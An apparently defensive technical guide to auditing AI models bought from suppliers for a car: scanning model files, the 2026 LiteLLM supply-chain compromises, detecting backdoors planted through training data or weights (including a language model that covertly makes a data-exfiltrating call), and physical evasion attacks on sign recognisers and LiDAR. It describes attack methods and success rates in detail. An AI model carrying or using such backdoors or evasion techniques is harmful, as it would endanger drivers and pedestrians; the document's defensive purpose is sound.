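The converted model then runs in a disposable virtual machine that logs its requests to the operating system. The recogniser should open its own files, use the processor and return its results. Any attempt to start another program or contact an outside address is a finding. The virtual machine needs the same operating system and supporting software as the real one. Ali and Case's tool missed five malicious models only because packages the models needed weren't installed, and it caught all five once the packages were added. The time this step takes is no reason to skip it, since half of ModelShield's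 scans took 12.3 seconds or less.

The auditor then checks the name and version of every library in the bill of materials against public vulnerability databases. The bill of materials should include the runtime library, the cropping code and the conversion tools. This check matters even when the model is in a code-free format, because a deliberately malformed file can exploit a bug in the program that reads it.

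Finally, the auditor judges whether an attacker could reach each flaw. Suppose the recogniser's runtime library has a bug in the part that opens JPEG pictures. An attacker can't use the bug in the car, which feeds the model raw camera frames and never opens a JPEG, but the bug is dangerous on the supplier's training computers, which open thousands of JPEGs from the labelling firm. Tools that analyse driving software without running it can help find ways to reach a flaw, but a person has to confirm them. The auditor should write down the reasoning, because a later update could make the car open JPEGs.

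### LiteLLM: an attack through the tools

All these checks start from what the supplier delivers, but attackers can also attack through the software around a model. LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that gives programs a single interface to many companies' language models but contains no model itself. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) puts its downloads at more than 95 million a month. The cabin assistant's supplier could plausibly use LiteLLM on its servers to pass harder requests to the bigger model.

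Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026. The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used when building releases. On 19 March, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, attackers redirected version labels in Trivy's automation code to a malicious release. LiteLLM's maintainers believe this gave the attackers access to their publishing process. On 24 March, somebody uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, bypassing the project's normal release system. Both versions contained code that stole passwords and cloud keys, and they were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

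The malicious code in version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM ran when a program imported one part of the package. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that version 1.82.8 also contained a .pth file that ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. A developer discovered the malware partly by luck. According to Snyk, a bug made it start copies of itself until his computer ran out of memory, and he traced the problem to the package.

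LiteLLM's maintainers stopped releases for a week and rebuilt their release system from scratch (LiteLLM, *v1.83.0*). On 21 October the rebuilt system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that the company had put in a public repository in May, which led to the theft of three GitHub access tokens. The company noticed the mistake that month and removed the file but didn't cancel the key (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The attackers used stolen tokens to submit and approve the malicious packages (Arghire, 2026, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*).

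The package stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that ready-to-run copies with labels such as "latest" stayed up for almost an hour longer. Martin cites the security company Wiz's estimate of 49,000 downloads. The attacker was trying stolen cloud passwords within about four and a half hours of the upload.

Few of the checks on the model itself would have helped.

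| Step | Likely effect on the two LiteLLM attacks |
|---|---|
| Quarantine | A one-week wait would have avoided all three malicious versions |
| Identify formats | A list of files could have revealed the unexpected start-up files in 1.82.8 and 1.107.0 |
| Scan the model | No effect, because the attackers changed no model file |
| Convert the model | No effect, for the same reason |
| Load in isolation | Nothing valuable to steal, and a log that could show the attempt |
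| Match known vulnerabilities | No warning during the attack, but a way to find affected computers afterwards |
| Judge reachability | Useful for 1.82.7, but misleading for the other two if the auditor asks only whether a program imports the package |

The vulnerability databases were too slow because they can list an attack only after someone discovers it. Schaumann (2026) circulated the public advisory in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* on 25 March, a day after PyPI had blocked the packages.

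An auditor can sometimes tell from the settings that an accidental flaw isn't reachable, but malicious code may run whatever the settings are. A critical login flaw that LiteLLM fixed in the spring affected only installations with an optional login method switched on, so most users could rule it out. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the October malware, like the malware in version 1.82.8, ran every time Python started. An auditor therefore has to ask whether the package is installed anywhere. LiteLLM's maintainers could answer that question in May, when attackers published a malicious version of a package from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that LiteLLM neither installs nor imports that package.

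The list does not include comparing a package with its public source code or verifying its signature. The comparison would have exposed the code added in the March attack, because the public source code was clean. Verifying the signature would have wrongly reassured the buyer in the October attack, because the project's own system had signed the package.

The March attack also shows that an auditor's own tools can be compromised. Trivy is a security scanner, and the same campaign later reached KICS, a scanner from Checkmarx, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). Each added scanner gives more software access to the supplier's files. The auditor should pin every tool to a known version, check its hash and run it without passwords or network access. Pinned versions protected users of LiteLLM's official container image in March, because the image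 didn't fetch the new packages.

Waiting a week before updating also delays real security fixes. LiteLLM's maintainers warn that attackers with AI agents can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. An integrator therefore needs a faster process for urgent fixes, in which somebody reads the changes and tests the update in isolation on the day it appears.

### Banning risky formats or scanning them

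An integrator could refuse any delivery that contains pickle files, because scanners miss some malicious files and a car's computer does not need pickle. This rule is easy to apply, and two auditors would reach the same answer. The supplier can usually export an ordinary vision model to ONNX or safetensors with little work.

The ban has limits. ONNX supports only some operations, so an unusual model may not convert. Digregorio and colleagues also point out that a weights-only file still needs separate code to define the model, and that code can be malicious. The ban also comes too late to protect the supplier. If the supplier's engineers opened an infected pickle file from the university group, the malicious code could have changed the recogniser's weights before the engineers exported them to a clean safetensors file.

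The integrator should ban pickle in deliveries and require the supplier to scan what it downloads. The integrator should also scan the code-free files it accepts, since this usually takes seconds and can catch a mislabeled pickle file. If a model can't be converted, the integrator can allow an exception for that version only, provided that the supplier signs the file and engineers open it only in isolation. The integrator can treat a compiled engine that only the supplier can build the same way, provided that the supplier also hands over the source model and a record of the build.

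For the cabin assistant, the integrator can apply the ban to the small model in the car. The integrator never receives the bigger model on the supplier's servers, so the contract should require the supplier to run the same checks there, including on packages such as LiteLLM, and show the auditor the results.

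## Testing for hidden behaviour planted during training

A model file can pass every check for malicious code and still contain a backdoor, because a backdoor can consist entirely of ordinary weights. To find one, an auditor has to search for a trigger that only the attacker knows.

### How a backdoor gets in

Suppose somebody at the labelling firm wants the sign recogniser to read stop signs as speed limit signs. They add a small yellow sticker to a few hundred pictures of stop signs and label those pictures as 80 km/h signs. Training adjusts the weights to fit these pictures too, so the model learns to read a stop sign with the sticker as an 80 km/h sign. The attacker can also put the sticker on other signs and label those correctly, which teaches the model to react to the sticker only on stop signs.

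*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how test teams planted such triggers for TrojAI, a research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Some triggers worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour. Others changed the colour tone of the whole picture, as a photo filter does. A trigger could make models that locate objects miss an object, detect one that wasn't there, or put an object's outline in the wrong place.

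Anyone who can change the base model's file can plant a backdoor without poisoning the training data, by editing the weights or hiding the backdoor in the computation graph. Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove backdoors, and an early one in an image classifier survived fine-tuning.

Poisoning a model may not take much data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, using far more text for the larger ones. The number of documents needed to poison a model stayed roughly the same, and the same pattern held in fine-tuning. A supplier therefore can't assume that a larger dataset protects against poisoning.

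Ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors because the test images don't contain the trigger. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) reports that four lane detectors lost only 0.2 to 2.1 percentage points of accuracy on normal images after a backdoor was planted. Retraining a model without a backdoor could easily cause a change of that size.

### Demonstrations on driving models

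The best-documented vehicle experiments concern lane detection. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Han, Yang and colleagues poisoned between 20 and 100 of 3,626 training images so that two traffic cones, one upright and one lying beside it, would trigger the backdoor. When the cones appeared, the models' predicted direction was off by an average of 18.5 to 25.7 degrees, depending on the model, compared with about 3 degrees at most for the same models without a backdoor. They reported a success rate of about 96% with less than 3% of the data poisoned.

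The researchers also tried the attack on two real vehicles. One, a small unmanned vehicle, misidentified a right turn as a left turn and hit the trees beside the road. These demonstrations show that the attack can work outside a dataset, but its success rate was not measured.

The mud-patch attack in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* is less affected by changing conditions than an attack that uses cones. The score counts the lane points that land near the attacker's chosen line. Attacks that hardly worked still scored about 53%, probably because some points match that line anyway. On one model, the cone attack's score fell from 94% to 55% when the cones moved and to 51% in bright sunlight, where it may have failed completely. The mud patches scored 87% and 92% under the same two conditions. Across the four models, they averaged 83% to 95% with 10% of the data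 poisoned and 67% to 88% with 1% poisoned.

Other researchers have varied the trigger:

- **Traffic signs.** *FIGhost* (2025) uses fluorescent ink on real signs. An ordinary sticker affects every passing car until somebody removes it, which makes the attack harder to time and easier to discover.
- **LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light.** *MOBA* (2025) chooses surface materials by how they reflect the laser, and *Mirage* (2026) plants a backdoor with correctly labelled training data.
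- **Vision-language driving models, which interpret both pictures and text.** The attack in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) needs particular graffiti and a particular cross-language phrase at the same time.
- **Models that predict the next video frames.** In *BadDreamer* (2026), a yellow delivery rider vanishes from the predicted frames, and the software that plans the car's path receives a clear road.

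An auditor who searches only for small stickers would miss several of these.

Testers need a different kind of search for the cabin assistant. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned to make an extra function call that sends data out whenever the system date is in 2026. The call doesn't change the reply the user sees, so a tester who only reads the replies would miss it.

### Reconstructing the trigger

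If a small sticker can turn any stop sign into a speed limit, an optimisation program may be able to find that sticker from the weights. Neural Cleanse, an early tool for image classifiers, starts with clean pictures and a suspected target answer *t*. It looks for a pattern *p* and a mask *m*, which marks where the pattern covers the picture, that minimise

loss(*f*(*x*′), *t*) + *λ* · size(*m*), where *x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *p*.

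Here *x* is a clean picture, *x*′ is the same picture with the pattern added, and *f* is the model. The loss is small when the model gives the answer *t*, and *λ* sets how heavily the search penalises large patterns. The program repeats the search for every possible answer. If most answers need a pattern covering a third of the sign but "80 km/h" needs only a tiny patch, someone may have planted a trigger for that answer during training.

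The search takes a lot of computing. With 60 sign types (an illustrative number), there are 60 possible target answers to test, or 3,540 combinations of sign type and wrong answer if the trigger works on only one type of sign. One TrojAI team cut the search time by 62% to 99% by focusing on the answers whose patterns were shrinking fastest.

The sign recogniser also reports positions, so testing it requires a tool for object detectors, such as ODSCAN from the same programme. ODSCAN places a patch near an object, adjusts it for a few steps, then continues with the detections that are moving most clearly towards the wrong answer. Reese and colleagues report an average accuracy of 94% on 594 models, against 61% for adapted older tools. A scan took a few hundred seconds, while some older tools needed 50 hours on average.

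A clean detector may have a patch that fools it more than half the time because of what it learned from normal data. On a backdoored detector, a search for the trigger may recover only a rough copy that works 50% to 70% of the time. Success rate alone may therefore not separate the two, so ODSCAN also compares how confident the model is in each wrong answer. Lane detectors are harder to test because Neural Cleanse needs a list of possible answers, and a lane detector outputs lines.

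For language models, some tools look for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. BAIT, another TrojAI tool, tries each possible first word fragment after many ordinary prompts and checks whether one continuation becomes almost certain. It averaged 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This approach suits backdoors with a fixed output, but TrojAI's later language models answered the question correctly and then moved into an advertisement they generated, so there is no single sentence to find.

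Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, detected 36 of the 41 language models that had fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%.

A search may also find only phrases close to the trigger. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases about deployment for a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, but none set off the backdoor. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), however, words other than the planted trigger did set off harmful replies. An auditor should therefore try variations of any suspicious phrase before dismissing it.

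### Examining weights, activations and data

Some tools check for backdoors without running the model, by computing statistics from its weights and comparing them with those of many models already known to be clean or backdoored. This is fast and works best on small models, but the traces a backdoor leaves in the weights become too faint to detect in large ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that needs no known models for comparison. It recovered part of the trigger phrase from all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models. It failed when the attacker trained the model to evade it, although traces of the trigger remained in the weights.

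*Activations* are the intermediate values that a model computes between input and output. TrojAI's testers trained simple classifiers to detect an active backdoor from these values. The classifiers scored 0.998 when the planted response came straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come later. The testers trained them on examples of the trigger, which an auditor normally doesn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that other classifiers have worked without such examples, though only on models that researchers had backdoored themselves.

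An auditor can look for a backdoor by comparing the delivered model with a trusted one. The sign recogniser's base model is public, so the auditor can subtract its weights from the delivered ones and examine only what fine-tuning changed. This won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model. TrojAI teams also trained new "student" models to imitate a suspect model and compared their weights with the suspect model's. Larger differences pointed to a backdoor.

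If the supplier shares its training data, the auditor can search it for poisoned pictures. One method runs every training picture through the model and looks for a small group whose activations differ from those of other pictures with the same label. Stop signs mislabelled as 80 km/h signs, for example, may stand out from real 80 km/h signs. Checking labels by hand also helps. The smallest attack by Han and colleagues poisoned 20 of 3,626 pictures, and a random sample of 500 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

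A person checking the training pictures must still recognise the poisoned ones. Han and colleagues also made poisoned pictures that look normal and are correctly labelled at full size. When the training software shrinks one of them, it becomes a picture of a different road with the two cones on it. The auditor should therefore inspect the pictures after resizing.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can miss |
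|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the trigger | Weights, some clean inputs, much computing | Large, variable or picture-wide triggers |
| Examine the weights | Weights, and usually many known models of the same type | Faint traces in large models, and attackers who know the test |
| Examine the activations | Weights, inputs and usually examples of the trigger | Triggers unlike those examples |
| Compare with a trusted model | Weights, and a trusted model or clean data | A backdoor that both models share |
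| Filter the training data | The complete training data | A tampered base model, or poison that looks normal |

None of these methods, applied only to the delivered file, covers behaviour that appears only after conversion.

### How far the TrojAI scores carry over

TrojAI is the largest public test of these methods. Its testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and ran the teams' tools on models the teams had never seen. The main score is the chance that a tool rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. In four early rounds with traffic signs pasted into street scenes, the best trigger-reconstruction tools scored 0.91 to 0.93. They scored 0.96 and 0.93 in two rounds on object detectors. Four teams scored 1.00 in a language-model round, but that round had only 12 test models.

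These scores don't reliably predict how well a tool will work on a new supplier's model. Teams tuned their tools to each round, and one tool that did well on the last of the early traffic-sign rounds did poorly on the two before it. Tools also raised false alarms on clean models that had learned misleading shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass.

Weaker backdoors can be harder to find. Four tools had perfect scores in the language-model round, but when testers ran them on models whose triggers worked less reliably, the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker triggers had lowered scores only slightly. An attacker may accept a weak trigger, since a sticker that fools one car in five could still cause a crash on a busy road.

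### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient test will find. The trainer produces a model together with a secret key, and anyone with the key can change any input slightly so that the model gives the wrong answer. They call the backdoor undetectable if no program that runs in a practical amount of time can tell the model from an honestly trained one.

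The proof for black-box access applies to any model. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, like the ones suppliers put on model files. If an input contains a valid signature, the model changes its answer. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the signing key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

The proof for white-box access is much narrower, applying to certain networks with a single hidden layer, trained by particular methods that start from random numbers. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with those random numbers. Under standard assumptions about the difficulty of certain mathematical problems, an auditor with all the weights and data still can't detect the backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa,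 July 2026) extended white-box undetectability to a large class of deep networks. The backdoor in that paper gives unusually similar outputs for very different inputs, but that alone doesn't let an attacker produce whatever output they want.

For the sign recogniser, this means that black-box tests can never rule out a backdoor. The published white-box proofs show that even full access to a model isn't always enough to find one, though they don't establish that someone could hide an undetectable backdoor in this particular fine-tuned model. A signature trigger depends on exact input values, which a camera would probably alter. Text reaches the cabin assistant unchanged, so the assistant doesn't have that protection.

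An attacker who can only poison labels has less power. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker can plant a trigger rule through labels alone, a defender with the weights can reconstruct that rule from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. An auditor rarely has such examples before an incident, but they could be useful afterwards, so the integrator should keep the camera frames from any unexplained misreading.

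Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss defences that don't depend on detection. A supplier could prove that it ran the agreed training program correctly, provided that the random numbers used in training came from a source it couldn't control. The car could add random noise to each input to disrupt the trigger, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a trigger to withstand it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues later proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their method depends on mathematical patterns in the correct answers, which may not exist for road signs.

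### What an alarm or a clean result means

Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 90 of the 100 with backdoors and 4,995 of the 99,900 without. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models, or about 1.8%, would have a backdoor.

The result depends heavily on how common backdoors are. All the rates below are illustrative.

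| Models with a backdoor before the test | Alarms that are real | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | About 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 in 20 | 49% | About 1 in 180 |
| 1 in 2, as in TrojAI | 95% | About 1 in 10 |

Nobody knows what share of the models sold to carmakers contain planted behaviour. An auditor who can't trace the base model, or who finds a mismatched hash, has reason to assume a higher share, so the origin check affects how the auditor interprets the detector's result.

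An alarm should therefore lead to more tests before anyone accuses the supplier. A second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of alarms that are real from 1.8% to about 24%, but only if the two made mistakes independently, which they would not if both reacted to the same harmless shortcut. A better test is to reconstruct the suspected trigger, print it and put it on a real sign in front of the car's camera. If the recogniser misreads the sign, the integrator has a problem to fix, whether somebody planted the weakness or the model learned it by accident.

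When a search finds no backdoor, the auditor should report which triggers it covered and how well it worked on similar models, because the model could still have a backdoor that the search missed. For example, the auditor might report that a search for patches covering up to 5% of a sign found nothing, and that the same search found 45 of 50 backdoors that the auditor had planted in copies of the model (illustrative figures). The auditor should also list the triggers that nobody searched for, such as changes to the colour of the whole picture.

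### Removing or containing a backdoor

If the evidence is too weak, retraining from a trusted base model with checked data is probably still the best option for a model the size of the sign recogniser. A little extra training on clean pictures costs less but is less reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature backdoors can survive this kind of training. In experiments, language models kept planted behaviour through standard safety training.

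*Pruning* removes the parts of a network that seem to serve the backdoor. Han and colleagues found that light pruning left their lane backdoor working, while heavier pruning also damaged normal lane detection. In a TrojAI round on image classifiers, a simple pruning method left triggers working 24% of the time and cut accuracy on clean models to 51%. Another method, which corrects activations while the model runs, left triggers working 7% of the time and kept accuracy on clean models at 98%. However, its developers trained it on 288 similar sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and few integrators could assemble such a collection. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved. After any repair, the auditor has to repeat both the accuracy tests and the backdoor search.

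Redundant sensors help if an attacker can't fool them all with the same trigger, but adding a second sensor doesn't guarantee this when one model combines the data from both. In *BadFusion* (2024), a trigger that only the camera could see changed what a combined camera and LiDAR model detected, and the material triggers in *MOBA* also worked against such models. Comparing the sign recogniser's reading with the map's speed limit is a stronger check, because the map doesn't depend on the recogniser's weights.

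The integrator can also limit the effect of a wrong output. The speed limiter could ignore any reading more than, say, 20 km/h below the map's limit until the driver confirms it. A backdoor that reports 30 km/h on a motorway would then put a wrong number on the display but wouldn't slow the car. For the cabin assistant, code outside the model can block calls to any function or internet address that isn't on a fixed list, and log every attempt. These limits still work if the auditor has missed the backdoor, but they cause some inconvenience, such as making the driver confirm a genuine 30 km/h limit at new roadworks.

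## Testing driving models against manipulated signs, roads and sensor data

A sign recogniser with no backdoor can still misread a deliberately altered sign. These evasion attacks can also use a patch on the road or laser pulses aimed at a LiDAR. The auditor tries them on a computer first and then in a car, because many that work on a computer fail on the road.

### How an attacker calculates the change

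An evasion attack is an optimisation problem. Let *x* be a picture of a 120 km/h sign, *y* the correct answer and *f* the model. The attacker looks for a change *δ* that will

maximise loss(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), subject to size(*δ*) ≤ *ε*.

The loss is high when the model's answer is wrong, and *ε* is the largest change the tester allows. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as 30 km/h, minimises the loss for that answer instead.

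*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) names two standard methods, both requiring white-box access. The fast gradient sign method calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, then changes every pixel by *ε* in that direction in a single step. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps, recalculating the direction each time and trimming any pixel's total change to at most *ε*. It is slower but usually finds a stronger attack.

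A printed pattern has to work in more than one image, because the sign looks larger as the car approaches and the light changes too. Attackers therefore maximise the average loss over many random sizes, angles and backgrounds, a method called *expectation over transformation*. Most also penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce, according to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025). *The Outline of Deception* (2025) explains that printed changes usually have to be much larger than digital ones to survive the effects of the camera, the viewing angle and the weather.

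### How large a change to allow

When testers make faint changes across a whole image, they usually limit the largest change to any single pixel value, known as the L∞ norm of the change. *AD²* (2026) used limits of 4 and 8 in simulated driving and measured how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a change of 8 is about 3% of the range, which most people wouldn't notice.

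A sticker can have any colours, so auditors limit its area and position. For example, an auditor might allow stickers that cover up to 10% of a sign's face and leave the digits clear.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues) describes LiDAR attacks by the angle they cover and the number of points they remove or add. The researchers' lasers removed at least 96% of the measured points in a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high, which is large enough to hide a pedestrian.

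There are no agreed limits for road vehicles, partly because there is no way to convert between measures such as 3% of a pixel's range, 10% of a sign's face and 20 degrees of a LiDAR scan. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that studies are hard to compare because they use different datasets, models, metrics and assumptions about the attacker. It calls for a standard protocol that specifies the permitted change.

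A harder problem is that a limit on the size of a change, *δ*, is normally a proxy for what a person would overlook, but drivers also overlook many things they can clearly see. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes posters, designed with an image generator, that look like graffiti or logos but that a recogniser classifies as road signs. The posters don't alter an existing sign, so there is no *δ* to measure, and the study surveyed 121 people instead. About 21% saw a real sign in the posters, compared with 90% for a genuine sign, and 41% thought the images were likely to appear in daily life.

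Until there is an agreed limit, an auditor can test several and report the success rate at each. For the sign recogniser, that might mean stickers covering 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the sign. A reader who thinks 20% is unrealistic can ignore that result and still use the others.

### From a stored picture to a moving car

Testers usually work up through four steps, each of which replaces something simulated with something real.

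| Step | What the tester alters | Camera | What processes the picture | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, white-box | Pixels in a stored picture | None | The model on a computer | A wrong answer for one picture |
| Printed object | A real sign, sticker or poster | A real camera, at set distances | The model on a computer | A wrong answer in one frame |
| Closed track | The same object beside a private road | A camera in a moving car | The converted model, ideally with its tracking software | A wrong output during one approach |
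| Whole vehicle | The same object | The car's own | The car's own hardware and software | A wrong limit on the display, or wrong braking |

An attack that scores highly in digital tests may work on only one model. Ma and colleagues pasted several attacks into 1,000 digital scenes and ran eight detectors on them. An older attack called SIB made the detector it was designed for detect a stop sign in 98.6% of scenes, but it fooled the other seven in only 0.5% to 20.4%. Their own attack, DiffSign, averaged 82.7% across all eight. An auditor has the supplier's weights and can design attacks for the exact model, which outside researchers testing commercial cars usually can't do.

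At the second step, light and distance also affect the results. Ma and colleagues printed fake signs made with DiffSign on posters 60 cm wide and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The attack worked in 83.3% of frames overall. The fake stop sign succeeded in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but 47.8% at night, while the fake 5 km/h sign stayed above 96% in all conditions.

*The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) also tested its attack on a closed road, with fluorescent ink on a sign and an ultraviolet lamp two metres away. The ink hid the sign from one detector in 92% of frames at 200 lux, but in only 31% at 3,000 lux. Ma and colleagues measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day, so the attack would probably be even less effective in ordinary daylight. The test used a Tesla, but a dashcam sent its video to a separate computer, so Tesla's own recogniser was not tested.

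Another gap at this step is testing at high speed. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) used a moving car to test signs lit with infrared light, but only at 10 and 30 km/h. At motorway speed, the example recogniser would have far fewer frames in which to read each sign.

Closed-track tests can also record how a car brakes, not only whether an attack worked. In *Will it stop?*, Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026) drove two production cars towards a stationary vehicle, without any attack. Emergency braking acted mostly at the last moment, while adaptive cruise control slowed the cars more gradually and in a wider range of conditions. The consequences of missing an object could therefore depend on which function is active, so an auditor should record when the car starts to brake and how hard.

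### Published sign attacks on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recogniser, using altered speed-limit signs. For several years afterwards, most researchers attacked their own copies of public models, and it was unclear how well their attacks would work on commercial cars.

In a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang and colleagues tried published academic attacks on four commercial car models, in 30 combinations, and ran each combination three times. The attacks had no effect in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6%.

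One likely reason is that the attackers had no access to the commercial models. Another is sign memory, which three of the four cars had. If a car stores a sign as soon as it recognises it, an attacker has to hide the sign in every frame. For illustration, if an attack has a 95% chance of hiding a sign in each frame, independently of the others, and the sign is in view for 60 frames, the chance of hiding it throughout is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

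Sign memory also helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false reading may be enough. If frames were independent, a 5% success rate per frame would give a chance of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, of at least one false reading in 60 frames. Real frames aren't independent, and a car may require several readings before it stores a sign, but memory still raises the attacker's chance of success. Wang and colleagues included sign memory in their formulas for success because a per-frame rate can badly overstate the success of attacks that hide a sign and understate the success of attacks that fake one.

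Ma and colleagues' attack is of the second kind and did much better on real cars. They drove two commercial car models from different brands past their posters ten times per scenario, with the poster straight ahead or off to one side. A passenger watched the display for a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" warning. After each pass, they drove away until the car's sign memory had cleared. The posters worked in 97% of passes, although the paper doesn't give the number of scenarios this covers.

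The two studies don't contradict each other. One tested many existing attacks on four car models, and the other tested a new attack, suited to sign memory, on two. The newer result matters more for the example recogniser because an attacker can choose the method that works best.

Both studies measured what the car recognised, but a wrong sign on the display doesn't always change how the car drives. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, where DiffSign caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs and the older attacks caused none. The simulated car recognised the sign from one older attack, SIB, only at short range, too late to affect its driving. The example car sends its sign reading to the speed limiter, so the auditor has to test the limiter too.

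### Why tracking defeats some attacks

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, examined how well attacks that hide objects from a detector work against software that tracks objects between frames. They printed altered stop signs, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and fed each detector's miss rate at each distance into a driving simulator. The attacks succeeded 5% to 71% of the time against the detectors alone, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

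The tracking software starts following a sign after the detector finds it in a few consecutive frames, and drops it only after the detector misses it in a longer run. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. At 15 to 20 metres from the sign, one of the attacked detectors still found it in 90.4% of frames, so the car registered the sign in time to brake.

The 71% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It averages results from nine distance bands, and in the five farthest, that detector missed unaltered stop signs too. Those bands still counted as complete successes for the attack.

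The researchers then redesigned the attacks for the whole system. A sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears *s* = *fL*/*D* pixels wide, where *f* is the camera's focal length. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has roughly size *s* is proportional to 1/*s*², so the sign looks small for most of the approach. Earlier attacks weighted every size equally. The new ones weighted sizes by 1/*s*² and concentrated on the distances between where the detector first finds the sign and where it is too late to brake. The stop-sign violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average.

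The redesign also increased collisions with pedestrians. The simulated car hit a pedestrian wearing a patterned T-shirt in about 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with the new one.

Attacks on the road surface need similar tests. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites earlier work in which a patch on the road made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. In these tests, the car's distance from the lane centre is a better measure than the share of frames with a wrongly detected lane line, because a brief detection error may not affect the steering.

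### Attacks on LiDAR

Besides the camera-only sign recogniser, an auditor may receive an object detector that uses LiDAR. Sato and colleagues aimed lasers from the roadside at a car that drove towards a pedestrian at up to 60 km/h. Their equipment could follow the car from 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, one attack hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian, which they took as the braking distance. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time at distances between 10 and 40 metres.

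A second attack targeted a LiDAR that checks whether returning pulses are its own. At 60 km/h, the attack was counted as successful 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres, but the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time at that distance without any attack, so the attack had no measurable effect there. Beyond 50 metres, the attack succeeded every time, and the detector missed nothing in the unattacked runs, so the attack caused the misses.

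The researchers also attacked a small test vehicle running open-source self-driving software. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car. In another test it stopped for a wall that didn't exist. These runs were limited to 5 km/h and 15 km/h, so no experiment combined high speed with a vehicle that was driving itself.

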